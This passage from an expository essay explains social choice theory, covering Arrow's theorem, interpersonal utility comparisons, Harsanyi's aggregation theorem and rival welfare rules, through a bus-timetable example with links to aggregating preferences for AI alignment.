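Arrow looked for any rule at all that turns people's rankings into a social ranking, and he asked it to meet four conditions:

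- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a complete ranking without circles, whatever rankings people have.
- Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the social ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B, and not on where anyone places C.
- Non-dictatorship: nobody's strict preferences always prevail regardless of what the others want.

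He proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of people. Majority voting fails the first condition because it ranks the options in a cycle for the passengers above.

The theorem is about rules that receive no information about how strongly anyone prefers A to B, or about who is better off than whom. Pearce illustrates how much this leaves out with five kindergarten children and two options, x and y. Four children prefer x and one prefers y, so on these rankings alone x looks better. But the four get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth has a fatal illness that only y will cure. These details don't change any child's ranking, but almost anyone who knew them would choose y.

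Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that utilities from lotteries, like the ones in the first section, are not enough to escape the theorem. They show how the differences between a person's utilities compare in size, but comparing two differences takes at least three options, and the independence condition restricts the rule to two at a time. Because the zero and unit are arbitrary, Ann's 10 and 8 for A and B could just as well be 1 and 0, so the rule can use only the fact that she prefers A.

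### What each kind of comparison permits

Sen's solution was to let the rule compare different people's utilities. In the following years he, Claude d'Aspremont, Louis Gevers and Kevin Roberts worked out which rules each kind of comparison makes possible. They identified which changes to the utility numbers preserve all the meaningful information, then required that these changes never affect the social ranking. The table gives the results for rules that satisfy unrestricted domain, Pareto, independence and anonymity (treating everyone alike).

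| What the numbers convey | Changes the rule must ignore | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal: each person's ranking | Any order-preserving change, separately for each person | None |
| Cardinal: also the relative size of each person's steps | A new zero and a new unit for each person | None |
| Comparable units: whose step is bigger | A new zero for each person, one new unit for all | The sum |
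| Comparable levels: who is better off | One order-preserving change for all | The utility at a fixed rank, such as the lowest, the middle or the highest |
| Comparable units and levels | One new zero and one new unit for all | The sum, the fixed ranks and various mixtures |
| Ratio scale: also how far someone is above a meaningful zero | One new unit for all | Many more, including the product when all utilities are positive |

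The result for comparable units is the most useful one for defending the sum. If a rule treats Ann and Ben alike (anonymity), then 0 for Ann and 3 for Ben is as good as 3 for Ann and 0 for Ben. The rule also has to ignore any constant added to all of one person's utilities, so we can add 5 to all of Ann's and 4 to all of Ben's without changing the ranking. This makes 5 for Ann and 7 for Ben as good as 8 for Ann and 4 for Ben. Moving points from one person to another never matters, so only the total can matter. D'Aspremont and Gevers found that weighted sums also qualify if anonymity is dropped.

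Comparable units require more than a ranking of gains and losses. Suppose the company knows that Cara would lose more from a change than Ann would gain, and also more than Ben would gain. It still doesn't know whether she would lose more than the two of them would gain together. Roberts proves that if a rule may use only a ranking of such gains and losses between the two options at hand, it can at most give equal weight to two people and ignore everybody else, which is little better than a dictatorship. To get a usable sum, the company must bring in other options, such as a third timetable under which Cara would lose exactly as much as Ben would gain from the change. With enough options, it can construct a common unit.

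If utility levels are comparable but units are not, the company can say that Cara is worse off than Ann but not by how much. The social ranking then has to follow the utility of whoever occupies one particular rank. The middle passenger has 9 under A, 6 under B and 5 under C, so a rule based on the middle rank picks A, while a rule based on the lowest rank picks C. Singling out the lowest rank requires a further condition, that people with lower utility count at least as much as people with higher utility. Minimal equity, a weaker condition that Blackorby and Bossert (2004) define in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, is not enough, because it excludes only an extreme preference for inequality and every fixed rank except the highest satisfies it. Maximin, the rule that ranks options by the worst-off person's utility, therefore depends on a judgement about fairness as well as on the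 lack of information.

Even when both units and levels of utility can be compared between people, the available rules are peculiar. Roberts takes a society of two people and supposes that utilities of 10 and 10 are exactly as good as 8 and 14. Changing the zero and unit for both people can turn the second pair into 9 and 12, or into 6 and 18, while leaving 10 and 10 as it was. All four pairs must then be equally good. Such a rule can penalise inequality, but it can't penalise large inequalities more than proportionately. It must also make the same trade-offs in a society in misery as in one in luxury, since adding a constant to everybody's utility doesn't change how it ranks the options.

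### Checking a table from the AI literature

Berdoz and Wattenhofer include a similar table in their appendix, citing Roberts's original 1980 paper. Their table omits some rules that appear in Roberts's later account. For comparable levels, it lists only the lowest and the highest utility, although the middle one also qualifies.

For comparable units and levels together, it lists the lowest, the highest and the sum. That list is right only if the rule must also satisfy separability, which means ignoring people whom a choice doesn't affect. Without separability, the company could also add up the ratings and count the lowest one twice. This rule gives 21 for A, 22 for B and 20 for C, and its ranking stays the same when everyone's zero and unit change in the same way.

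The appendix also reverses a chain of implications. It states that a rule that ignores changes to a shared unit must also ignore separate changes to each person's zero and unit. The sum is a counterexample, because it ignores the first kind of change but not the second.

There is also a problem with the original paper's theorem that any rule of this kind has a welfare function W behind it. Hammond (2020), in *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*, constructs a two-person example that meets all of Roberts's conditions, but that no continuous W represents. A slightly stronger continuity condition repairs the theorem. Any rule that must ignore a constant added to everyone's utility satisfies the new condition, which covers every row of the table above except the last. On a ratio scale, the theorem still holds if all utilities are positive, because one can take logarithms, but it fails when utilities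 may be zero or change sign. Berdoz and Wattenhofer mostly assume positive utilities, so the correction has little effect on their argument. The omissions in the table matter more in practice, because a developer who relied on the table would think there were fewer formulas to choose from than there are.

### What happens when Cara's scale is off

The levels of information become easier to see when one changes Cara's ratings and leaves the others alone.

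| Rule | Ratings as given (A, B, C) | Cara's ratings doubled | 5 added to each of Cara's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | **20**, 18, 15 | 21, **22**, 20 | **25**, 23, 20 |
| Product | 90, **192**, 125 | 180, **384**, 250 | **540**, 432, 250 |
| Lowest | 1, 4, **5** | 2, **6**, 5 | **6**, **6**, 5 |

Adding 5 to Cara's ratings raises all three sums by 5, so A still has the highest sum, but doubling her ratings changes which option has the highest sum. Doubling her ratings also doubles every product, so B still has the highest product, and the company doesn't need to know how large her unit is. It does need to know where her zero is, because adding 5 to each of her ratings puts A ahead of B. Choosing by the lowest rating depends on both her unit and her zero. People sometimes recommend the product because it needs no comparison of units, which is true, but it requires knowing Cara's zero,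 which the sum does not.

The company may not need an exact answer. If one of Cara's points is worth w of the others' points, the totals are 19 + w for A, 14 + 4w for B and 10 + 5w for C. A has the highest total when w is below 5/3, B when w is between 5/3 and 4, and C when w is above 4. Someone who is sure that w lies between 1 and 1.5 can choose A. Someone who can only say that w lies between 1 and 3 can rule out C but can't decide between A and B.

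In 1970 Sen proposed partial comparability, which ranks two options only when all the plausible scales agree on their order. His example was that Nero surely gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. I think this is the most reasonable position for a system that collects ratings, though the system will sometimes have to report that it can't rank two options.

### Normalising the ratings

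A common shortcut is range normalisation, which rescales each person's ratings so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. Ann's ratings become 1, 0.6 and 0, Ben's become 1, 0.25 and 0, and Cara's become 0, 0.75 and 1. The totals are 2 for A, 1.6 for B and 1 for C. Doubling Cara's original ratings or adding 5 to them no longer changes these totals, so her caution as a rater doesn't affect the result.

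Scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 assumes that the distance from worst to best is equally large for everyone. This is absurd in Pearce's kindergarten. Each of the four healthy children gets 1 for the extra toy and 0 for going without it, the sick child gets 1 for living and 0 for dying, and x wins by four to one. Berdoz and Wattenhofer require people to report utilities within a fixed range, but note that this doesn't make the reports comparable.

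Range normalisation also makes the result depend on which options are on the list. Suppose the company adds "no bus", which all three passengers rate 0. Each passenger's scale now runs from no bus to their favourite timetable. The totals become 2.20 for A, 2.27 for B and 2.06 for C, so B wins because of an option that nobody wants. The company could fix the endpoints in advance, say at the best and worst commutes a person can imagine, but it would then have to assume that the difference in utility between those two commutes is the same for everyone.

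If the company has only rankings, it can use the Borda rule, which gives each person's last choice 0 points, the next one 1 point and so on. Roberts describes this as what a utilitarian would do without further information, since any step in a ranking is then as likely to be large as any other. Under this rule, A gets 4 points, B gets 3 and C gets 2, so A wins. But if the company adds two bad timetables, D and E, which Ann and Ben rank last and Cara ranks between B and A, the totals for A, B and C become 8, 9 and 8, and B wins.

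A third approach measures everyone's utility in money. For each timetable, the company works out what income would leave Cara as well off in some benchmark situation as she would be under that timetable, and does the same for the others. The results are comparable because somebody has decided to treat a pound as the unit of benefit, even though a pound may make much more difference to Cara than to Ann.

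### Replies to Robbins

Harsanyi (1955) answers Robbins by describing how people compare utilities in everyday life. To compare Ann's gain with Cara's loss, I imagine being Ann, with her tastes, job and upbringing, and then being Cara, with hers. It isn't enough to imagine myself waiting at Cara's stop, since I might not mind the wait. The method assumes that human minds work in broadly the same way, so that differences in satisfaction come from differences in bodies, histories and circumstances, which we can investigate. The article also derives a weighted sum of utilities, and on Harsanyi's view, whether the weights are objective depends on how much of this information is available.

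Robbins could correctly reply that no observation tests the assumption of similar minds either. But we rely on the same assumption when we conclude that a stranger with a broken leg is in pain, and few people are willing to give up that conclusion. The objection is stronger for finer comparisons. Similarity makes it quite credible that a cure matters more to the sick child than a toy does to the others, but it helps much less in deciding whether Cara's 3 points outweigh Ann's 2.

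Imagined exchange also causes trouble when two honest observers disagree about Ann and Cara. In *Objective Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1995), Roberts examines how to merge such conflicting comparisons into one set. If they contain only levels and units, then under mild conditions the only way is to adopt one observer's comparisons and disregard the rest, so there is a dictator again. If the comparisons are ratio-scale, one can combine them by raising each observer's figures to a power and multiplying the results.

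*The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Drakopoulos, 1989) identifies another group of economists, who agreed with the positivists that comparisons are value judgements but still accepted them as a basis for policy. Robbins's own assumption that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction fits this approach. For the bus company, it would mean announcing that a point counts the same for every passenger, as a vote does in an election. Discovering that Cara is a cautious rater wouldn't refute this rule, because the rule doesn't depend on points measuring equal amounts of satisfaction. But the company could then no longer claim that timetable A produces the most satisfaction.

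Pearce argues against Arrow's independence condition. He imagines a sympathetic observer who must rank the options for a society and learns only how its members rank them. She has beliefs about the experiences that might lie behind each set of rankings, and she updates them rationally. She treats people symmetrically and follows any unanimous preference. Such an observer satisfies three of Arrow's conditions, so by Arrow's theorem she must violate the fourth, independence. Pearce concludes that the information independence excludes is always valuable, and he reads the theorem as a warning against discarding it.

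The judgement of Solomon, an example that Piotr Dworczak suggested to Pearce, shows how a third option can be informative. Two women claim a baby, and each prefers keeping it to giving it up. Solomon proposes cutting it in half. One woman would rather lose the baby to her rival than see this happen, and the other would not. Nobody wants to carry out the third option, but Solomon can tell from the women's attitudes to it who should have the child.

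Arrow defended independence with the case of a candidate who dies after the votes are in. He thought it obvious that one should strike out the name and count the remaining rankings as if the candidate had never stood. Pearce answers that what people thought of the dead candidate is still evidence about their other preferences. I think Pearce is right that independence isn't a requirement of rationality. But his observer needs prior beliefs about how strongly people feel, and when Ann and Cara disagree she has to weigh one against the other. Pearce cites Clifford Hildreth's 1953 remark that any rule without a dictator already makes such comparisons. A company that drops independence must also accept results like the one above, where adding timetables D and E, or "no bus at all", changed the choice between A and B.

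### The incentive to exaggerate

Solomon's test worked because the false claimant didn't realise it was a test. Passengers who know how the company will use their ratings can misreport them to their advantage. If Ann and Ben report honestly and Cara reports 0 for A, 0 for B and 10 for C, the totals are 19, 14 and 20. Cara gets her favourite timetable, which came last when everyone was honest.

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a theorem about rules that pick a single winner from people's rankings. If such a rule accepts every possible ranking and can produce at least three different winners, either one person always gets their way or someone can sometimes do better by misreporting. Berdoz and Wattenhofer mention the theorem in one line and omit the three-winner condition. Without that condition, the theorem is false. For example, if a company always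 runs timetable B whatever anyone reports, nobody's ranking determines the result and nobody can gain by misreporting.

Asking for ratings instead of rankings doesn't help. Gibbard's version of the theorem covers any procedure in which people's reports determine the outcome without chance. If there are at least three possible outcomes and no dictator, somebody will sometimes have to guess what the others will report before deciding on their own report. Range normalisation doesn't solve the problem either. When "no bus at all" was on the list, B narrowly beat A, and Ann could have reversed this by rating B no better than no bus.

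The theorem shows that opportunities to misreport exist, but not how often they arise or how much harm they do. For a sum of ratings the harm can be serious, because exaggeration destroys the information about intensity that the ratings were meant to collect. If Ann and Ben respond to Cara by giving 10 to A and 0 to everything else, the totals are 20 for A, 0 for B and 10 for C. This is in effect a vote, which A wins by two to one. In the kindergarten, the four children who want another toy can each report 10 for x and 0 for y, and the sick child can't report anything higher than 10.

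Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, is more optimistic about strategic behaviour. In his models, strategic voters choose the option with the highest total utility more often than sincere voters do, under all the commonly used voting rules he had studied. Strategic votes tend to go to options with broad support rather than those with a few passionate supporters and many opponents, so strategic voting lets people express how strongly they feel even when ballots don't record it. He avoids Robbins's problem by assigning the utilities himself and using the same ones to judge every rule.

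This is encouraging for ordinary ballots, but it doesn't apply to adding up ratings. If honest ratings equal people's utilities, their sum always identifies the best option, so strategic voting can only make the result worse. Lehtinen acknowledges that such a rule would be ideal with honest voters but is so easy to manipulate that very few theorists expect it to work.

A system that collects ratings therefore has to make honesty worthwhile or make dishonesty ineffective. Economists know of payment schemes that make honesty worthwhile by charging each person for the loss their report imposes on others. These schemes measure utility in money, though, so they give more influence to people who can afford to pay. With thousands of passengers, a single rating rarely changes the timetable, so most people have little reason to rate strategically. Organised groups still do, and so do groups of raters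 whose judgements train an AI model. The company could also publish less about how it uses the ratings, but this would make its decisions harder for passengers to check.

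## Combining utilities: the sum and its rivals

Suppose the company now has honest ratings on a scale that all three passengers share. It still has to choose a formula for combining them, and different formulas lead to different timetables.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 20 | 18 | 15 | A |
| Sum of square roots | 7.16 | 7.28 | 6.71 | B |
| Product | 90 | 192 | 125 | B |
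| Lowest rating | 1 | 4 | 5 | C |

For a long time nobody had much of an argument for summing utilities. Greaves remarks that Bentham tells his readers to add up everyone's good and bad but never explains why. Harsanyi supplied arguments for the sum in 1953 and 1955.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the 1955 article, starts with a concession. The naive idea of welfare as a sum of measurable utilities had not survived its critics, and Bergson's social welfare function left the formula to each person's value judgements. Harsanyi then shows that three assumptions remove most of this freedom:

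- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- Society's preferences between lotteries satisfy them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society (Pareto indifference).

In the notation of Mongin (1994), therefore, u = Σ aᵢuᵢ + b, where u is society's utility, uᵢ is person i's utility, aᵢ is a fixed weight, and b is a constant that affects no choice. The weights are all positive if society also prefers one lottery to another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other (strong Pareto).

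None of the assumptions mentions adding. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show where the addition comes from. Put Ann and Ben on scales from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best, and write W(a, b) for society's utility when Ann has a and Ben has b, with W(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann a and Ben b, and tails gives both of them 0. In the second, heads gives Ann a and Ben 0, and tails gives Ann 0 and Ben b. Ann has an even chance of a in both, and Ben has an even chance of b in both, so neither cares which toss takes place. By Pareto indifference society doesn't care either, and since it ranks lotteries by expected utility,

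½W(a, b) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b),

which simplifies to W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b).

Next, we hold Ben's utility at 0. Ann is indifferent between a utility of a for certain and a draw that gives her 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise, so W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0). By the same reasoning, W(0, b) = b × W(0, 1). Society's utility is therefore a weighted sum, a × W(1, 0) + b × W(0, 1).

The proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Ben, an assumption Harsanyi didn't make explicit until 1992. Other proofs avoid it, but they need more algebra and don't fix the weights uniquely.

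A society that maximises the expected lowest utility violates Pareto indifference for lotteries. Suppose one fair coin toss gives Ann and Ben either 10 each or 0 each, and another decides which of them gets 10 and which gets 0. Ann and Ben each have an expected utility of 5 from either toss, so both are indifferent. But the expected lowest utility is 5 for the first toss and 0 for the second, so the society prefers the first. Someone who thinks equality matters in itself may agree with that preference, and so have a reason to reject Pareto indifference for lotteries.

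If the ratings are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the theorem also limits how society can rank the timetables. Consider a draw that gives A with a 25 per cent chance and C otherwise. The draw is worth 6 to Ben and 4 to Cara, the same as B, but only 6.25 to Ann, who rates B at 8. By strong Pareto, B is better than the draw. A society that obeys the axioms therefore can't rank B below both A and C, even though the passengers disagree about every pair of timetables.

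It can still put any of the three first, because the theorem does not fix the weights. In the last section, C came first once each of Cara's points counted more than four times as much as each of the others'. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that no version of the theorem can guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each person's utility has a meaning of its own. If the theorem assumes only Pareto indifference, a weight may even be negative. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), a machine-learning paper that uses the theorem to combine objectives, presents this as an advantage, because if everyone except a sociopath is indifferent, society may want the opposite of what the sociopath wants.

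*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) adds that when people's preferences are diverse enough, every social preference that obeys the axioms is a linear combination of their utilities. With three timetables, Ann's and Ben's ratings alone are diverse enough. Pareto indifference alone therefore rules out no social preference here, and only the requirement that weights be positive prevents B from ranking last.

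Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive equal weights from a further principle, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This principle seems hard to reject, but it has an odd effect on the timetables. Ben's and Cara's ratings total 10 under every timetable, so with equal weights the sum ranks the timetables by Ann's ratings alone.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a rule that slightly violates the Pareto principle is still close to a weighted sum.

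### When people agree for opposite reasons

The theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Suppose the company can run B or apply to the regulator for A, with C as the fallback. Ann puts the chance of approval at 90 per cent, so the application is worth 9.5 to her, against 8 for B. Cara puts it at 10 per cent, so the application is worth 4.6 to her, against 4 for B. Both favour applying, but Ann because she expects A and Cara because she expects C. If both put the chance at 50 per cent, both would prefer B.

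Two people may agree on a choice because they hold beliefs that can't both be right, so respecting their agreement would mean respecting both beliefs. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that when the probabilities are given, society can respect unanimous preferences between lotteries and also judge final outcomes by a Pareto principle and a theory of rational choice. It can't generally do both when people have their own probabilities, and Harsanyi's theorems fail for the same reason.

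A planning system could take the utilities from the passengers and the probabilities from its own forecasts. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont defended this division by arguing that people are sovereign over their tastes, but that their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. This repairs the argument for the sum, but the system will sometimes reject an option that every passenger wants.

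### The impartial observer

In his other argument, from 1953, Harsanyi considers what a rational and sympathetic observer would choose for society given an equal chance of becoming anyone in it, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. On the passengers' ratings, timetable A gives an expected utility of 6.67, B gives 6 and C gives 5, so the observer chooses A. Since the number of people is fixed, maximising this average is the same as maximising the sum.

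Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version of the proof relies on a principle of acceptance, under which an observer who had to take Cara's place would rank prospects exactly as Cara does. This determines the observer's utility for being Cara, except for its zero and unit. To set those, the observer still has to compare being Cara under her best timetable with being Ann under Ann's best timetable, so the argument depends on the comparisons discussed in the last section.

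John Rawls also asked people to choose principles without knowing their place in society, behind what he called a veil of ignorance, but he reached a different conclusion. His parties represent social positions rather than individuals. They are not allowed to use probabilities, and they choose as if the worst position would be theirs. Applied to the ratings, this reasoning leads to C. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that such caution is irrational, because a New Yorker who followed it would turn down a far better job in Chicago in case the plane crashed. Rawls could answer that the parties choose once, for their whole lives, and might lose things that no later gain could replace. That answer is fair when the choice concerns slavery, but it applies less well to choices about bus timetables.

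### What the theorem adds up

Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, accepted Harsanyi's theorem but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but the theorem is about sums of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which also depend on how a person feels about risk.

Suppose the ratings measure well-being correctly, but all three passengers are cautious, with utilities equal to the square roots of their ratings. Ann would then need a 64 per cent chance of A, instead of 60, to give up B for the draw between A and C. Under the theorem, the company should add the square roots, which puts B first. So the theorem can support either of the first two rows of the table, depending on the passengers' attitude to risk.

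Getting from the theorem to the sum of well-being requires Bernoulli's hypothesis, the further premise that a prospect is better for a person exactly when it gives them more expected well-being. As John Broome noted, this looks implausible at first, because it makes a moderately good life no better than an even chance of doubling its well-being or losing all of it.

Broome also suggested a way to defend the premise. If well-being has no natural quantities before we define them, we can use Bernoulli's hypothesis as the definition. Greaves similarly argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not pick out one precise scale, just as "twice the size" can refer to the side of a box or to its volume. If so, there was no exact original doctrine that Harsanyi failed to prove. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) answer Sen differently. They begin with a utilitarian sum for outcomes without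 risk and assume that its ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets the theorem's conditions. It then follows from the theorem that outcomes are evaluated by a weighted version of that same sum.

Greaves's defence is attractive partly because the other ways of putting numbers on well-being also have problems. Health economists sometimes ask how many people in one state of health would balance one person in another, but this already assumes that we can add well-being across people. Asking how many years in one state are worth a year in another assumes that later years of a long life count as much as earlier ones.

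Her defence is much less help to a company that collects satisfaction scores. The scores are on their own scale, and the company can't cite Harsanyi for adding them unless passengers are also neutral about gambles in points, when some may be cautious and others bold. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the theorem, combined with impartiality, requires everyone to have the same attitude to risk in well-being, and they suggest that neutrality is then the natural one. But people plainly differ in how cautious they are, which could equally be taken as evidence against the premises.

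### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond disputed the assumption that society's preferences should satisfy the axioms, and independence in particular. Suppose one seat is left on the last bus, and Ann and Ben want it equally. Society is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Ben, so by independence it must also be indifferent between giving it to Ann outright and tossing a coin for it. Many people think the toss is better because it gives Ben a chance.

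*Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) replaces independence with axioms that favour the toss. The resulting formulas contain squares or products of people's expected utilities. For example, (1 + u₁)(1 + u₂) gives 2 if Ann gets the seat for certain and 2.25 for a fair toss. A toss weighted two to one gives 2.22, whichever person it favours.

Harsanyi replied that giving artificial randomisation a moral role of its own leads to highly counterintuitive policies. Under the formula, for example, society would give up part of the only benefit it has to distribute in order to hold the toss. Suppose that the toss takes so long that the seat loses a tenth of its value. Ann and Ben then each have an expected utility of 0.45, and the toss scores 2.10, still above the 2 for giving the seat to one of them outright. It is also unclear when to stop tossing. Once the coin has come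 up for Ann, the situation looks just like giving her the seat outright, so a planner who considers only the future would want to toss again. The usual answer, which Mark Machina gave in 1989, is that the planner should remember that Ben has had his chance.

A defender of the sum can also count the unfairness as part of the outcome. If Ben resents having had no chance, his utility is lower when the company hands Ann the seat, and the toss gives the higher sum. But if the company always favours Ann and Ben never finds out, the unfairness does not lower his perceived utility.

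### Separate people, monsters and tiny gains

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls objected that utilitarianism doesn't take the distinction between persons seriously. It makes sense for Cara to put up with the dentist today to have healthy teeth next year, because she gets the benefit herself. Under timetable A, she puts up with a bad bus service and Ann and Ben get the benefit. The objection also weakens the impartial-observer argument, since the observer gambles on living one of the three lives, while in society all three are lived by different people.

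Utilitarians can answer that every timetable leaves someone worse off than they could have been, so a company that treats passengers as separate people still has to weigh their interests against each other. The aggregation theorem doesn't require treating them as one person. This answer is correct, but it leaves open whether the weighing should depend on who is already badly off.

Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, which gets far more utility from any resource than everyone else loses by giving it up. Maximising the sum means giving everything to the monster. A scale that stops at 10 prevents this, but only because it doesn't record the monster's full gain. Some utilitarians accept the conclusion and say that people can't really imagine a being whose life is worth so much.

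The reverse case, in which small gains to many people outweigh large losses to a few, matters more in practice for large systems. Suppose that a new timetable raises the utility of a million passengers from 5 to 5.01 and lowers that of another thousand from 10 to 1. The gains total 10,000 points and the losses 9,000, so a company that maximises the sum adopts the timetable, though most of the passengers who gain would hardly notice. Adding the square roots of the utilities leads to the same decision, with a gain of 2,235 and a loss of 2,162. If the company multiplied the utilities instead, it would reject the change, but it would accept it if about 1.15 million passengers gained.

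### Maximin, priority and the product

Maximin avoids both problems by using only the lowest rating. The standard objection is that it ignores everyone else. It prefers ratings of 5, 5 and 5 to ratings of 4.9, 10 and 10, and in a city of a million passengers it would choose the whole timetable based on the rating of the person with the worst commute. A refinement, leximin, compares the next-lowest ratings when the lowest are tied, but it also prefers 5, 5 and 5 in the first example.

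Maximin over ratings also differs somewhat from what Rawls proposed. As quoted in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, his principles first require equal basic liberties for everyone. They then allow social and economic inequalities only if these are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and benefit the least advantaged the most. The principles apply to society's basic institutions, and Rawls measured advantage by things like income and opportunity, not satisfaction.

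Prioritarianism, which Derek Parfit named in the 1990s, is less extreme. Everyone's gains count, but they count for more the worse off the person is. One version adds up the square roots of people's utilities, so raising Cara from 1 to 4 adds 1 to the total, almost twice as much as raising Ann from 7 to 10. A prioritarian doesn't object to inequality as such, and so sees nothing good in making Ann worse off if this helps nobody.

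The main objections to prioritarianism concern how much priority to give the badly off and what the priority should apply to. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about the goals of a future AI, argues that intuitions about how to distribute goods are untrustworthy when applied to utility. (CEV, coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to give an AI the goals people would have if they knew more and had thought longer.) An extra £100 usually does more for a poor passenger than for a rich one, and the sum of utilities already takes this into account. A prioritarian who forgets this counts the poor passenger's larger benefit twice. But this doesn't settle whether an equal gain in well-being matters more for someone who is badly off, as prioritarians claim.

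The third rival, Nash welfare, multiplies the utilities. It comes from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, where each person's zero is what they get if the talks fail. Doubling anyone's utility has the same effect on the product, whether it takes Cara from 1 to 2 or Ann from 5 to 10. The standard objections are about the zero point. If one passenger has a utility of 0, the product is 0 whatever the others' utilities are, and two negative utilities multiply to a positive number. If zero is the status quo, as in bargaining, a rich passenger and a poor one both start at zero, so the product doesn't reflect that one was already better off.

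These rules also have trouble with risk. Suppose that Ann and Ben can have 4 each, or toss a coin to decide who gets 9 and who gets 0. The toss is worth 4.5 to each, so both prefer it.

| | 4 each for certain | Toss for 9 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8 | 9 |
| Sum of square roots | 4 | 3 |
| Product | 16 | 0 |
| Lowest | 4 | 0 |

Every rule but the sum overrules a unanimous preference. If the rules are applied to the expected utilities of 4.5 and 4.5 instead, they all pick the toss, but this gives up independence, as Epstein and Segal do. Harsanyi's theorem implies that every rival to the sum must either overrule some unanimous preferences or give up an axiom of rational choice. He advised people who found the sum too inegalitarian to give up the Pareto assumption and keep the axioms. That seems right for anyone who cares how lives turn out, because someone will end up with 0 even though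 the odds were equal beforehand.

### One formula for all four rules

A single formula, the power mean, covers the whole table:

M = ((u₁ʳ + … + uₙʳ) / n)^(1/r)

When r = 1, M is the ordinary average, which gives timetables the same ranking as the sum. When r = ½, M gives the same ranking as the sum of square roots. As r approaches 0, M approaches the geometric mean, which gives the same ranking as the product. As r falls towards minus infinity, M approaches the lowest utility. All the utilities must be positive when r is zero or negative.

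The company can use the formula to find how strong its priority for the worse off would have to be to change the decision. A has the highest score when r is above about 0.6, B when r is between 0.6 and about −3.8, and C when r is lower still. With r = 0.6, a small gain to a passenger at 2 counts 1.7 times as much as an equal gain to a passenger at 8. With r = −3.8, it counts almost 780 times as much. So anyone who would put this ratio anywhere between 2 and 700 can run B without settling on an exact number.

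*Social Welfare Functions*, a section of an online AI safety textbook, suggests that social welfare functions could support decisions by AI systems, and contrasts utilitarian functions with prioritarian ones. But all of these rules are welfarist, because they use only the ratings, whatever the value of r, so the promise to Cara's village still has no weight of its own.

### What people choose behind a veil

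Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what people would choose if they didn't know their own position. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, put a version of the question to 2,508 online participants in five studies. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees with the help of an AI assistant. The fields differed in how many trees they had, and participants expected a larger bonus for a larger harvest. (The other three members were bots, though most participants believed they were human.)

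Participants chose one of two principles for the assistant. The first, "Collect as many trees as possible", sent it to the fields that were already rich, while the second sent it to the most disadvantaged players. Weidinger and colleagues call the second principle prioritarian, but they define it as maximising the minimum, which is maximin. Participants in the control condition knew their own field before choosing, while those in the other condition learned it afterwards.

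In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil, with a wide margin of error (2.7 to 37.6). In two larger, preregistered studies, they were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high, the latter in a game where participants moved an avatar around the field. The effect also appeared when participants knew the others were bots, but not in the fifth study, which replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B".

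The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, among those who had chosen to help the worst-off and now stood to gain by switching, 66 per cent of the veil group kept their choice, against 30 per cent of the control group. Among those who had chosen the largest harvest and now stood to gain by switching, the figures were 29 and 33 per cent respectively.

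These results fit Rawls's prediction about the choice, but his explanation is harder to test. In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness in participants' explanations accounted for 51 per cent. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil makes people reason about fairness and doesn't merely make them cautious. However, participants gave their explanations after choosing, and most people would say they helped the disadvantaged "because it's fair", whatever their motive. The fifth study also suggests that the wording matters, since "most disadvantaged" prompts people to think about fairness.

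The experiment can't distinguish between the rules in the table, because participants distributed trees rather than utility. A utilitarian who thinks an extra tree matters more to someone with few trees might also help the worst-off. Participants also had only two principles to choose from. Weidinger and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which people favoured a guaranteed minimum combined with maximisation above it, and suggest testing such mixtures for AI. That would be useful, since a company is more likely to adopt a minimum standard of service than pure maximin.

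### When a decision changes who exists

So far, Ann, Ben and Cara exist whatever the company does. But a health service that divides its money between fertility treatment and care for the old also affects how many people there will be. The sum and the average always rank options the same way for a fixed group, but they can rank them differently when the options lead to different numbers of people.

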